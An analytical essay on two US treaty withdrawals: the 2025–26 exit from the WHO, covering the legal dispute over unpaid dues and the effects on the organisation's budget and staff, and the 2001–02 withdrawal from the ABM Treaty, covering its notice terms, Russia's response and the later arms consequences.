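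### The exit of January 2026

President Trump began the second US withdrawal from the WHO by signing Executive Order 14155 on 20 January 2025. The order's stated reasons were the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its inability to show independence from the political influence of member states. The United States gave formal notice two days later.

The United States also stopped paying its WHO dues. It already owed its 2024 dues, which were payable under President Biden. Just Security notes that the country often pays UN agencies late, so about half of the debt now in dispute began as an ordinary delay.

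The WHO's position on the proviso has become more cautious since then. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (February 2025) describes payment as "a condition of withdrawal" and calculates a budget without the American share of 22%, whether or not the United States turned out to owe it. By January 2026, the Director-General was asking the members whether payment was a condition at all, and which year's dues it covered. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO as Failure to Pay* that Steven Solomon, the WHO's chief lawyer, called the timing and manner of the American exit an "open question".

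The State Department treated the question as settled and said that month that the United States would pay nothing before it left. On 22 January 2026 the government declared the withdrawal complete, and a fact sheet from HHS, the US health department, states that the country "has completed the legal withdrawal process". Two days later the WHO (2026) published a statement regretting the American "notification of withdrawal". With that wording, the WHO acknowledged only that it had received notice, not that the withdrawal had taken effect.

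The two sides even quarrelled over the American flag that had flown outside the WHO's headquarters. Washington said the WHO would not hand over the flag because the organization had not approved the withdrawal. The US mission in Geneva later said the flag was on its way back to the United States.

### How large is the debt?

Reports put the unpaid dues at $133 million, $260 million or about $280 million. These figures probably describe almost the same debt, because the WHO bills the United States about half in dollars and half in Swiss francs. WHO's *Statement of Account* (2020) shows a charge for that year of $57.9 million plus 59.1 million francs, which were then worth nearly the same.

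| Reported debt | Probable make-up |
|---|---|
| $133 million | The dollar half only: about $65 million for each of 2024 and 2025, plus $3 million from 2023 |
| $260.6 million | Both halves for 2024 and 2025, at $130.3 million a year |
| $278–280 million | Both halves for 2024 and 2025, with the francs converted at a newer exchange rate |

Just Security gives the breakdown of the lowest figure. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) gives the annual sum of $130.3 million, almost exactly twice $65 million. For the total to rise from $260.6 million to $278 million, the dollar value of the half billed in francs must have risen 13%, from $130.3 million to $147.7 million, and the franc gained roughly that much against the dollar in 2025. This reconciliation is an inference from how the WHO bills, but the numbers fit it closely.

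The same confusion seems to have affected the debate in 2020. Commentators reported a debt of $99 million, which matches the dollar column of the WHO's account from that January. The next column listed another 99.1 million francs, so the United States owed about twice as much as they thought.

How much the United States must pay to satisfy the proviso depends on how one reads it. If only the dues for 2025 count, it would have to pay around $130 million at the older exchange rate. Just Security argues that it must at least clear everything owed up to the end of 2025, which comes to $260 million to $280 million. If the relevant year is 2026, when the exit was due, that year's dues must be added. Just Security puts them at just over $77 million, but this is probably only the half charged in dollars, in which case the total would exceed $400 million.

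### Is payment a condition?

The American government maintains that the 1948 arrangement does not require it to pay before leaving, a position that Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) says contradicts the text. The article quotes Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who thinks a sovereign country is entitled to leave even if it owes money. He compares the WHO to a boyfriend who says his girlfriend cannot break up with him because she still has his promise ring.

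UNESCO's rules offer some support for Washington's reading, since they let a member leave before it has paid. But the words "provided, however" normally introduce a condition, and the Senate chair in 1947 described payment as part of the act of withdrawal. The proviso would also add little if it only repeated the duty to pay dues, which every member already has.

A defender of the American position could reply that it did add something. It made clear that a country leaving in the middle of a fiscal year owes for the whole of it, which is close to the point that divided UNESCO's four lawyers in 1985. This is a respectable argument, though the wording and the Senate hearing together make the WHO's case the better one. (Whether the president also needed the consent of Congress, as the health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin argues in Fortune (2026), is a separate dispute.)

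The WHO's 34-member Executive Board could have advised the Assembly on the US withdrawal when it met from 2 to 7 February 2026, but it took no position. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reports that Israel was the only board member to mention the withdrawal. China, which was not on the board, expressed astonishment at the silence.

Israel's ambassador, Daniel Meron, said that the withdrawal had taken effect on 22 January and that there was no valid reason to discuss it further in the WHO. His delegation argued that pressing a state to act against its own decision infringes its sovereignty, and that other disputes between a member and the organisation do not affect the right to leave. It added that further debate would use scarce resources without changing anything in practice.

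The practical part of this case is hard to rebut, because the United States was not going to attend or pay whatever the board said. The legal part is weaker, because the United States itself made its right to leave conditional on paying its dues, and it is hard to see how applying that condition infringes its sovereignty. China replied that members "cannot enter or exit at their will", but conceded that the WHO's membership rules have gaps and asked for better ones.

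### Two decisions in May

On 21 May 2026, a WHO committee agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027. It was applying a general rule that lets the WHO suspend the vote of any member whose arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years. The United States was on a list with nine developing countries, including Burundi, Nigeria and Panama, and the committee approved the whole list by consensus.

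Burci takes the decision to mean that the WHO still considers the United States a member. In Health Policy Watch, he called it politically and legally "consequential", although he acknowledged "unavoidable ambiguities". His inference is reasonable, since the Assembly would have no reason to suspend a non-member's vote. But the delegates adopted the decision as a routine measure on arrears, and none of them spoke about the United States. They did not declare that it was still a member, and a later Assembly could still accept its withdrawal.

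Iran and Grenada had also faced losing their votes, but both paid enough to keep them, and the committee took them off the list that morning. The threat of suspension evidently has some effect on governments that want to vote. The United States had already said that it would not take part in regular WHO events, so the committee was threatening to take away a vote the country had already given up.

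The Assembly took up Argentina's case the next day. In February, the Executive Board had forwarded a draft from Argentina and Israel asking the Assembly to acknowledge the exit, despite the Director-General's advice and although several governments said they needed more legal analysis.

In May, Paraguay proposed that the Assembly formally recognise Argentina's withdrawal, while a group of countries led by Norway wanted to leave the matter vague. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a day of bargaining that ended in a compromise. The agreed text gave Paraguay an explicit mention of Argentina's notice but did not accept the notice.

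The text rules out further action for now and says that the WHO will always welcome Argentina's "full co-operation". BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026) reports that the Assembly used identical language in 1950. Burci expects the UN to go on listing both Argentina and the United States as members.

Sigrid Kranawetter, the WHO's director for governing bodies, avoids the word "withdrawal" in cases like Argentina's because she considers it legally incorrect. In her view, any government has the sovereign right to stop working with the WHO whenever it likes, but doing so does not end its membership. On this account, Argentina already has the freedom it wants without leaving, but its government also wanted to end its membership.

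### What a condition does when nobody can enforce it

The proviso failed to protect the WHO's budget. The Senate had meant it to prevent an abrupt loss of money, but one came within days of the notice. Bosi concludes that the WHO cannot compel the United States to pay and that losing its vote is unlikely to persuade the United States to do so. Diplomatic pressure may be the only option left, and Bosi does not expect it to work on the present administration.

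The proviso also has an effect that its drafters apparently did not plan, which is that the unpaid dues give the WHO a legal reason to keep the American seat open. Without the proviso, a year's notice would have been enough for the United States to leave, and the WHO would have had no ground for treating it as a member.

An administration that wanted to make the exit hard to undo had a reason to pay the debt, because the WHO could then hardly have disputed that the United States had left. By refusing to pay, the Trump administration has made it easier for its successors to return.

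A later president might be able to return by letter. If the WHO is right that the withdrawal has not taken effect, Article 68 of the Vienna Convention would still allow the president to cancel it, as in January 2021. The president could also simply resume participation, as the Soviet Union did.

According to Think Global Health, another advantage is avoiding a new ratification, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That may overstate the obstacle, since the United States joined in 1948 through a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house. Even so, a president is in a stronger position if the country can return without Congress's approval.

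The cost of returning is less certain. If the United States came back at the start of 2029 and the Assembly charged it 5% of its dues for 2026 to 2028, it would owe around $23 million for those years, based on dues of about $154 million a year. The precedent fits the dues for 2024 and 2025 much less well, because the United States was a full member in 2024 and was still serving out its notice in 2025. The WHO allows members in arrears to negotiate a repayment plan and recover their vote in the meantime, so the United States would not have to clear the older debt at once.

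A state can still return after an organization has recognized its exit. UNESCO accepted two American exits as final, and the United States rejoined after both, although it took almost 19 years the first time and four and a half the second. Refusing to recognize an exit also does not give a state a reason to come back. In the Soviet case, that reason came from a change of leadership.

It also leaves people unsure which rules apply while a state is away. Argentina has stayed in the Pan American Health Organization, which is older than the WHO and serves as its regional office for the Americas. Argentina's ambassador in Geneva promised that the country would keep following the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks (Fletcher 2026, *Argentina*). In early 2026 a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port reported a cluster of hantavirus infections.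 Think Global Health found it unclear whether Argentina had to report them to the WHO or to the regional body, and which of the two was in charge. Kranawetter said that the WHO had been working with Argentina on hantavirus "very closely", so the doubt over Argentina's status does not seem to have stopped them from cooperating.

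## What the US departure did to the WHO's money and work

The dispute over unpaid dues concerns only the smaller part of what the United States gave the WHO. Most of the money came as voluntary contributions, which the 1948 exit terms did not cover.

### How much of the WHO's income was American

Newsday reported that the United States was expected to provide $958 million of the WHO's 2024–2025 budget, nearly 15% of the total. American dues for those two years were $261 million, so about $697 million, or 73% of the American money, would be voluntary contributions.

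Other estimates of the American share run from 15% to 20%. They differ partly because some compare American money with the WHO's planned budget and others with its actual income, which emergency appeals can push far above the plan. American contributions also varied widely from year to year. According to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, American dues stayed between $109 million and $122 million a year from 2017 to 2024, while voluntary contributions rose from $105 million in 2020 to $694 million in 2022. The WHO's income could therefore swing by hundreds of millions of dollars without any member giving notice of withdrawal.

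The US Department of Health and Human Services gives a higher figure, a recent average of $111 million a year in dues and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. The pandemic years must have raised that average considerably, because projected voluntary contributions for 2024–25 were only about $350 million a year.

Some programmes relied on the United States for much more than its overall share of 15% or 20%. According to GMA News' *Trump’s withdrawal of US from WHO to impact global health*, the United States paid for 75% of the WHO's work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

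### Why a year's notice protected so little

Cullinan and Fletcher (2025) reported in *Finances to Dominate WHO Executive Board Meeting After US Withdrawal Notice* that the United States had frozen its payments to the WHO within days of giving notice in January 2025, although it still had a seat on the Executive Board and had registered a ten-member delegation for the board's next meeting.

According to the WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the American announcement led to the immediate termination of several agreements for voluntary contributions, and the WHO removed $259 million of unspent American money from its accounts. Of this, $125.4 million was for the base budget, which pays for the WHO's regular programmes, $100 million was for emergencies, and $32.6 million was for eradicating polio. Signed funding agreements therefore gave the WHO little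 protection.

The United States still owed its dues, but the WHO thought it was unlikely to pay them and lowered the total dues it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. The two losses together come to about $520 million. The WHO had written off all of it by the end of March, with almost ten months of the notice period left.

The WHO was $317 million short for the salaries of existing staff, even though it had or expected 96% of the money for its 2024–25 base budget. Donors had tied most of the available money to particular projects, and the WHO relies on untied money, including dues, to pay much of its staff. Losing a dollar of American dues therefore harmed the organisation's core more than losing a dollar of American grant money.

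UNESCO, which got only 8% of its budget from American dues, was less exposed.

### A smaller budget and a quarter fewer staff

In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about 15% less than the $4.97 billion base budget for 2024–25. News reports usually describe the cut as 21%, which is measured against the $5.3 billion that the WHO had originally planned, an increase over 2024–25. KFF reports that the whole budget, including emergencies and polio, fell by 9%, from $6.8 billion to $6.2 billion.

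The American exit was the main cause of the budget cut, but not the only one. In a March 2025 memo quoted in Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth*, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus also blamed other governments that had reduced aid to pay for defence. The loss of American money could not account for the whole $1.1 billion difference between the planned and approved budgets, because only $958 million was expected from the United States, and not all of that was for the base budget.

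The WHO began by restricting travel, freezing some purchases and not replacing retiring staff, which it expected to save $148 million in 2025. Tedros later announced deeper cuts that would reduce the number of departments from 76 to 34 and close some offices in rich countries, according to The Star's *World Health Organization scales back work after funding cuts* (2025).

The WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025. Devex reported provisional figures showing a fall of 2,371 by the end of June 2026, or about 25%. Of these people, 1,089 were leaving through retirement and other ordinary departures, and the WHO was terminating the employment of 1,282. (KFF dates the cuts to the first half of 2025, but staff numbers had fallen by only 9.4% by that December.)

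Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, complained in May 2026 that people expected the same results from the smaller workforce, and he asked member states to expect less.

### Which work lost money

In February 2026 the WHO was still 15% short of its reduced budget. Emergency preparedness, antimicrobial resistance, health financing and climate resilience had some of the largest gaps, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*.

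Some of these gaps existed before the American exit. In September 2024, four months before the notice, the WHO had raised only 52% of the base budget for its work on health emergencies. By March 2025 the figure was 62%, while the programmes for essential health services had more than their full budget. Donors like to pay for work on particular diseases, and the WHO cannot move that money to areas they neglect. With less money from dues, which it can allocate itself, the WHO was less able to correct the imbalance.

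The shortage was especially severe in Africa. The WHO Regional Office for Africa reported that the cuts had reduced the technical support its country offices could give governments. It put its funding gap for 2026–27 at $662 million, about 60% of the whole organisation's gap at the time.

The WHO also had little money in reserve when new outbreaks began. It pays for the first days of a response from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which is supposed to hold $100 million. By May 2026 the balance was below $20 million, a record low (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). Maria Van Kerkhove, who was running the WHO's epidemic department, called the fund "dangerously low". The separate budget for emergency operations was $553 million short.

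Ebola was then spreading quickly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and by August the outbreak was the fastest-growing ever recorded. A nearly empty fund and a smaller staff could plausibly have made the response harder. But the low balance shows only that the WHO had less room for error, and the speed of the outbreak does not measure the effect of the American exit.

Liu's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* reports an estimate that aid cuts have deprived 53 million people in crises of access to healthcare. This figure also calls for caution, because it reflects aid cuts in general. In the same period, the United States dismantled its own aid agency, USAID, and ended health projects around the world that the WHO did not run. It is not possible to say how many of the 53 million would have kept their access to care if Washington had stayed in the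 WHO.

### Raising dues to half of the budget

The WHO's members had begun to reduce its dependence on voluntary contributions before the United States left. In 2022 they agreed to raise their dues (assessed contributions) in steps until they covered half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. In 2020–21 dues made up only 16% of the approved budget.

The first increase, of 20%, applied to 2024–25. Members approved a second 20% increase, for 2026–27, on 20 May 2025 (WHO, 2025). Tedros later told the Executive Board that without it "we would have been in a far worse situation than we are" (UN News, 2026).

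The table shows the effect of the second increase. The 2024–25 figures for the United States and China come from Health Policy Watch, and those for 2026–27 are double the annual amounts in the draft WHO published in February 2025. The draft did not shift the American share to the other members.

| Dues in millions of dollars, two years | 2024–25, as planned | 2026–27, draft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 261 | Left out (would be 311) |
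| China | 181 | 276 |
| All other members | 706 | 799 |
| Total | 1,148 | 1,075 |

The increase almost made up for the lost American dues, leaving total dues 6% lower than before, but it did not replace the larger voluntary contributions.

The WHO's progress toward its target is less certain. Health Policy Watch reported that dues would make up 40% of the 2026–27 base budget, but the figures in the draft give a lower share. Without the United States, dues would total $1,075 million, or about 26% of the $4.2 billion budget. American dues would raise the share only to 33%.

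In May 2026 Tedros asked members to approve the "final three increases". If each were another 20% and the base budget stayed at $4.2 billion, dues would cover about 44% of it without the United States and 57% with it. Whether increases of this size reach the target could therefore depend on American membership.

Sassmannshausen reports that the WHO was collecting about 70% of its dues, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025. The United States owed about $130 million for that year, so it probably accounts for most of the shortfall. The other members seem to have paid close to 90% of what they owed.

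The next increase is for 2028–29. The WHO's regional committees were to discuss it in autumn 2026, and the Executive Board will consider it in early 2027, at a meeting that WHO (2026) calls crucial. The Assembly votes on it in May 2027, when the suspension of the American vote is due to begin.

The same Assembly will choose Tedros's successor, and the candidates have begun to take positions on money. Indonesia's health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, wants countries to pay more, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026). But he also thinks the WHO should focus on reordering its spending rather than seeking replacement funds.

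### Who replaced the American money

China now pays the most in dues. Its bill rises from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, partly because of the general increase and because the UN raised its share from about 15% to 20%. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that China resisted the increase in early 2025. China had more reason to object than most, since it would pay more than half of the extra money from the remaining members.

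Without the American share, China owes nearly 26% of the dues the WHO expects to receive, while the United States was never charged more than 22% under the recent scale. The reform makes the WHO less dependent on voluntary contributions, but the WHO still depends on one large member.

China has not replaced the voluntary money. In May 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years, which Caixin Global (2025) said made it the largest state donor. It is unclear how much of this is new. The rise in China's dues alone would account for about $250 million over five years, and Liu reports that its voluntary giving remained low in 2025. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, thinks China is unlikely to fill the major gaps because it contributes mainly through dues.

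Germany has become the WHO's largest government funder, counting all contributions, according to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Its support is especially useful because most of it is not tied to particular projects. But Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts the health ministry's main fund for international public health, which pays for voluntary contributions to the WHO, by 15.3%, to €47.3 million. Germany's WHO dues stay almost unchanged at €34.4 million.

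The WHO has also tried to collect pledges several years ahead. By March 2026, its first "investment round", launched in 2024, had brought in $3.8 billion for the years up to 2028, a little over half of the $7 billion the WHO wanted. By May, the WHO put the gap in its 2026–27 base budget at $420 million, or 10%, although it counted some money that had only been pledged.

### What Washington built instead

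In September 2025 the Trump administration presented an "America First" global health strategy based on agreements with individual governments. KFF reports that the administration has explored using such agreements to obtain information about outbreaks, and has considered building its own system to detect and respond to them. It has also declared that the United States will not be bound by the International Health Regulations.

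HHS argues that the United States for decades paid a disproportionate share of the WHO's costs. It says that working directly with partners protects Americans and makes it easier to account for how the money is spent. This argument has some merit, because a government that depends on American health aid has a good reason to answer when American officials ask about an outbreak, and Washington can stop paying for projects that fail.

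The weakness of such agreements is that they leave out some countries. Governments that need no American aid, including China's, have less reason to sign. The administration's main complaint against the WHO was about a pandemic that began in China.

Critics also doubt that separate agreements can replace a shared pool of data. The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the United States would lose its place in the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, through which countries share the flu data and virus samples used to develop each year's vaccines. The society's president, Ronald Nahass, expects the loss to "severely hamper" efforts to match vaccines to the strains in circulation. His prediction depends on the United States finding no other way to get the samples.

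Doctors Without Borders objects to the terms of the new agreements. Its American policy director, Mihir Mankad, says in CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* that State Department officials have openly told countries that health aid depends on their willingness to make a minerals deal. If so, a country's cooperation on outbreaks could become tied to an unrelated commercial dispute.

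Some US states disagree with the withdrawal and are seeking their own partnerships with the WHO.

### Israel's warning

Israel's delegation told the WHO Executive Board in February 2026 that "strong public voices" at home favoured withdrawal. It called the WHO too politicised and asked for a "brave conceptual overhaul". It warned that other states might follow the United States without formally leaving, by losing interest, contributing less and turning to other forms of cooperation.

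Israel is a close ally of the Trump administration and was sponsoring Argentina's attempt to have its exit recognised, so it had an interest in making it look as though more countries would leave. Its own exit would cost the WHO little, since its dues for 2026 are about $4.2 million. But the warning about quieter forms of withdrawal was reasonable. Germany plans to cut its international health fund by more than €8 million, about twice what Israel owes the WHO in a year.

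### What the WHO kept doing

Tedros told the same meeting that the WHO had "reached a position of stability". It had kept running its network of more than 740 measles and rubella laboratories, which processed over 700,000 tests. Preventive cholera vaccination had resumed after a three-year gap, and about 100,000 frontline health workers in two African countries had received Ebola vaccines. The WHO had also helped seven more countries introduce malaria vaccines. In May 2025, four months after the American notice, its members adopted a new agreement on preparing for pandemics.

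The WHO's report on its results for 2025 also shows progress, according to Global Issues' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026). Compared with 2018, essential health services covered 567 million more people, a figure that had risen by 136 million in a year, and 698 million more people were better protected from health emergencies. Both figures are well below the WHO's target of one billion.

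The WHO's own output is a more direct measure of the cuts' effect than these totals, because the totals depend mostly on what national governments do and many of the job losses came later. Channel Africa reports that the organisation missed about half of its output targets, and that financial pressure and the restructuring had affected its work.

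## The ABM Treaty: six months' notice and no return

UNESCO and the WHO carried on with less money when the United States left. The ABM Treaty had only two sides, so the American exit ended it.

### Why two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States had its site at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut it down in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

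The treaty also limited preparation for deployment. Article V banned the parties from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article IX stopped them from giving allies defences against long-range missiles or stationing such defences abroad. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites. Silos and large radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so each could expect a long warning if the other began to cheat.

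The treaty limited missile defenses because building them can give both sides a reason to build more weapons. Suppose a country feels safe as long as 200 of its warheads could reach its enemy after a surprise attack. If the enemy builds 500 interceptors that can each stop one warhead, the country needs 700 surviving warheads to be as safe as before. The enemy now faces 700 warheads instead of 200, so it has a reason to build more interceptors. With a cap of 100 interceptors, the country would need only 300 surviving warheads. Extra warheads are also fairly cheap, because one missile can carry several. Fifty missiles with ten warheads each would use up all 500 interceptors.

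A missile defence is even more threatening if its owner might strike first, because it would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived the attack. Even a limited defence could then matter, especially to a country with a small arsenal.

In the preamble, the two governments called limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". In Article XI, they promised to keep negotiating limits on offensive weapons.

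### Article XV, phrase by phrase

Article XV gave the treaty "unlimited duration", which meant that it had no expiry date. Either government could still leave, but it had to act and explain why instead of waiting for the treaty to run out.

Each party could withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", so neither needed the other's permission. A party could leave if it "decides" that certain conditions hold, so the withdrawing state itself judged whether they did.

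The events had to be "extraordinary" and "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". A new missile threat would plausibly have qualified, but a trade dispute would not, however serious. The treaty did not define "supreme interests", though the phrase suggests something close to national survival. The events also had to "have jeopardized" those interests already, so on a strict reading, a danger that a government expected in ten years was not enough.

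The six months' notice had to name the events, but the departing state did not have to prove that they had happened or that leaving would help. The treaty set up a joint Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could discuss "possible changes in the strategic situation", and they reviewed the treaty together every five years. But Article XV did not require a party to raise its concerns in the commission or at a review before giving notice, and neither could overrule its decision to leave.

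The clause was still much easier to use than the general law of treaties. In May 2001 President Bush gave a speech about how much the world had changed since 1972. Kirgis thought the administration was preparing to claim a fundamental change of circumstances. To do that, it would have had to show, among other things, that the parties had not foreseen the change and that the change had radically transformed their remaining obligations. By August John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, was citing Article XV instead.

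### Amend the treaty, or leave it together?

Before Bush took office, American governments had tried to adjust the treaty. In New York in September 1997, the United States and Russia agreed on a package of measures, some of which clarified what the treaty allowed. Russia tied this package to START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead.

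*Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) reports that many Russian politicians disliked START II but came to see it as leverage for saving the ABM Treaty. Russia ratified START II in May 2000 on the condition that the United States approve the 1997 package. It also declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START II. The United States never approved the package, so START II never took effect.

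The Clinton administration was also developing a limited national missile defence and wanted to amend the treaty to permit it. In April 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, repeated that Russia wanted to keep the treaty but was "ready to listen to any suggestions". The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours arms control agreements, reported his remarks at the time. Clinton and Putin met that June but did not agree on an amendment.

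The Bush administration wanted to leave the treaty jointly with Russia rather than amend it. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* quotes Putin as saying that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only how "to jointly leave" it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the United States had made a number of proposals, but admitted that it had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together. Washington made little attempt to amend the treaty in 2001, so it is hard to say that amendment failed.

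It is also unclear how much the treaty was hindering missile defence. Senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden argued that it did not yet prevent any test that the programme needed. The Pentagon could have built its planned site at Fort Greely, Alaska, under the treaty if it had used the site only for testing. But the treaty did forbid tests of sea-based defences, cooperation with allies on long-range defences and, most importantly, the nationwide system that the administration intended to build. An amendment could have permitted a small nationwide system and kept the ban on weapons in space, though it is unknown whether Russia would have agreed to the details.

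### The notices of 13 December 2001

Bush called Putin on 7 December to tell him that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. Six days later the United States sent identical notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the four states that still had nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

In the notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited two kinds of event as grounds for withdrawal. The first was that, since 1972, a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or tried to, and it had "recently been demonstrated" that some of them would use such weapons against the United States. The second was that several states were developing long-range missiles. The United States named none of these states or groups. It concluded that it had to develop, test and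 deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

This satisfied the form of Article XV but fit its substance only loosely. The spread of missiles over thirty years is a trend more than an extraordinary event. The demonstration was presumably the attack of 11 September, in which terrorists used airliners rather than missiles. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat to the country. In public, Bush stressed a different kind of reason. He complained in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001) that the treaty hindered the government from developing defences, which is an objection to the treaty's central purpose.

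A defender of the notice could reply that a government should not have to wait for a missile attack before deciding that its supreme interests are at stake. North Korea was working on long-range missiles, and the treaty had no provision for threats from third countries. That is a fair argument for changing the treaty, and under the clause Washington could judge for itself whether it also justified leaving.

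Biden told reporters the day before the announcement that he did not think the threats met the treaty's test, but that this "nice legal argument" probably could not stop the president. Russia did not press the legal argument either. Putin (2001) acknowledged in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* that the treaty gave each party a right to leave, and called the decision "a mistake". He told Russians that it did not threaten them, because their missiles could already penetrate any defence.

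Two weeks before the notice, the UN General Assembly had voted by 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution in favour of preserving the treaty. Other governments were not parties to the treaty, and America's allies said almost nothing critical in public after the notice.

### What each side did with 182 days

The notice period ran for 182 days, from 13 December 2001 to 13 June 2002. In 1984 UNESCO had used the year of notice to offer reforms that might keep the United States in. Russia instead treated the exit as settled and bargained over what would come next.

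Putin wanted a legal text on "radical, irreversible and verifiable cuts" in offensive weapons. Bush had already announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and was prepared to do so whatever Russia did. On 24 May 2002 the two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, which bound both countries to that range.

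Russia got less than Putin had asked for. The administration's own explanation of the treaty, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), shows that the parties had to meet the limit by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty would expire. There were no interim targets. For verification, the parties relied on inspections under an older treaty, START I, which was due to end three years before the deadline. Either side could keep the warheads it removed, so the cuts could be reversed.

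The exit terms were looser too. A party could leave the Moscow Treaty on three months' notice, half the period in the ABM Treaty. It also did not have to justify leaving by citing extraordinary events or a threat to its supreme interests, a duty the United States had just found slightly awkward. The administration said the new terms gave each party "greater flexibility" to respond to unforeseen circumstances. The concession may have seemed small between governments that now described each other as friends.

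Crews had started preparatory work at Fort Greely in 2001, and the Pentagon planned to finish six missile silos there by September 2004. Two days before the US withdrawal took effect, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued to stop it.

### 13 and 14 June 2002

The treaty ended on 13 June with little pageantry or protest, according to *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002). Igor Ivanov called the exit a "fait accompli" and promised to minimise the damage. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, dismissed American missile defences as "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response. On 15 June the head of the Missile Defense Agency broke ground for the silos in Alaska.

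Russia made its only formal reply on 14 June, when its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. The statement is reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). START II had not yet taken effect, so Russia was giving up the duty of a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect.

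The step was largely symbolic, since START II had never been in force and the Moscow Treaty set a lower limit on warheads. But the Moscow Treaty did not include START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, which the first President Bush had called "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". One incoming warhead can destroy many on the ground, which makes these missiles a tempting target, so their owner may want to fire them early in a crisis. Russia could now keep its old SS-18 missiles in service and, after some changes, put several warheads on its new ones. The second Bush administration did not seem to mind, and its spokesman said it had known Russia would do this.

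### Was the exit cheap?

For several years the withdrawal seemed, at least to its supporters, to have done little harm. In June 2001 Putin had warned that both START treaties would end with the ABM Treaty, and that missiles with several warheads would be "the least expensive answer" (quoted in armscontrol.ru's *What was new on START Web site?*). Other Russian officials spoke of more than 30 agreements collapsing. But Russia stayed in START I until it expired in 2009 and then negotiated a successor, New START. According to NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, the United States reached 2,200 deployed warheads by February 2009, almost four years early, and experts estimated that Russia had about 2,600 the following January.

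The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute sympathetic to missile defence, goes further and rejects the theory behind the treaty. It argues that American defences have not started arms races and that American restraint has not stopped other countries from building missiles. In its view, arms races result from political conflict.

Warhead numbers give this argument some support. Both superpowers added thousands of warheads in the decade after they limited their defences, and both made deep cuts in the decade after the limits ended. If defences were the main influence on the size of arsenals, arsenals should have shrunk in the first decade and grown in the second. But other factors also affected the numbers, since in 1972 the two countries had only just begun to put several warheads on each missile, and by 2002 the Cold War was over. We can conclude at most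 that defences were not the main influence.

The opposing argument concerns the kinds of weapons Russia built. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and an intercontinental hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres on its way to the target. He described them as a response to the end of the ABM Treaty. His account appears to fit the history, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the US exit. The analysis also cites China, which has put several warheads on some of its missiles and tested an orbital weapon twice in the summer of 2021.

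The date of the first glider test is weaker evidence than it looks. Russia could hardly have designed such a weapon from scratch in two years, so work must have begun while the treaty was still in force. Putin also had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Still, all three Russian weapons are expensive ways to get around missile defences, and it is difficult to see why Russia would have wanted them if it had expected those defences to stay within the treaty's 1972 limits. Russian planners had watched the United States work towards a national system since the 1990s. The US exit probably confirmed a fear they already had and made the spending easier to justify.

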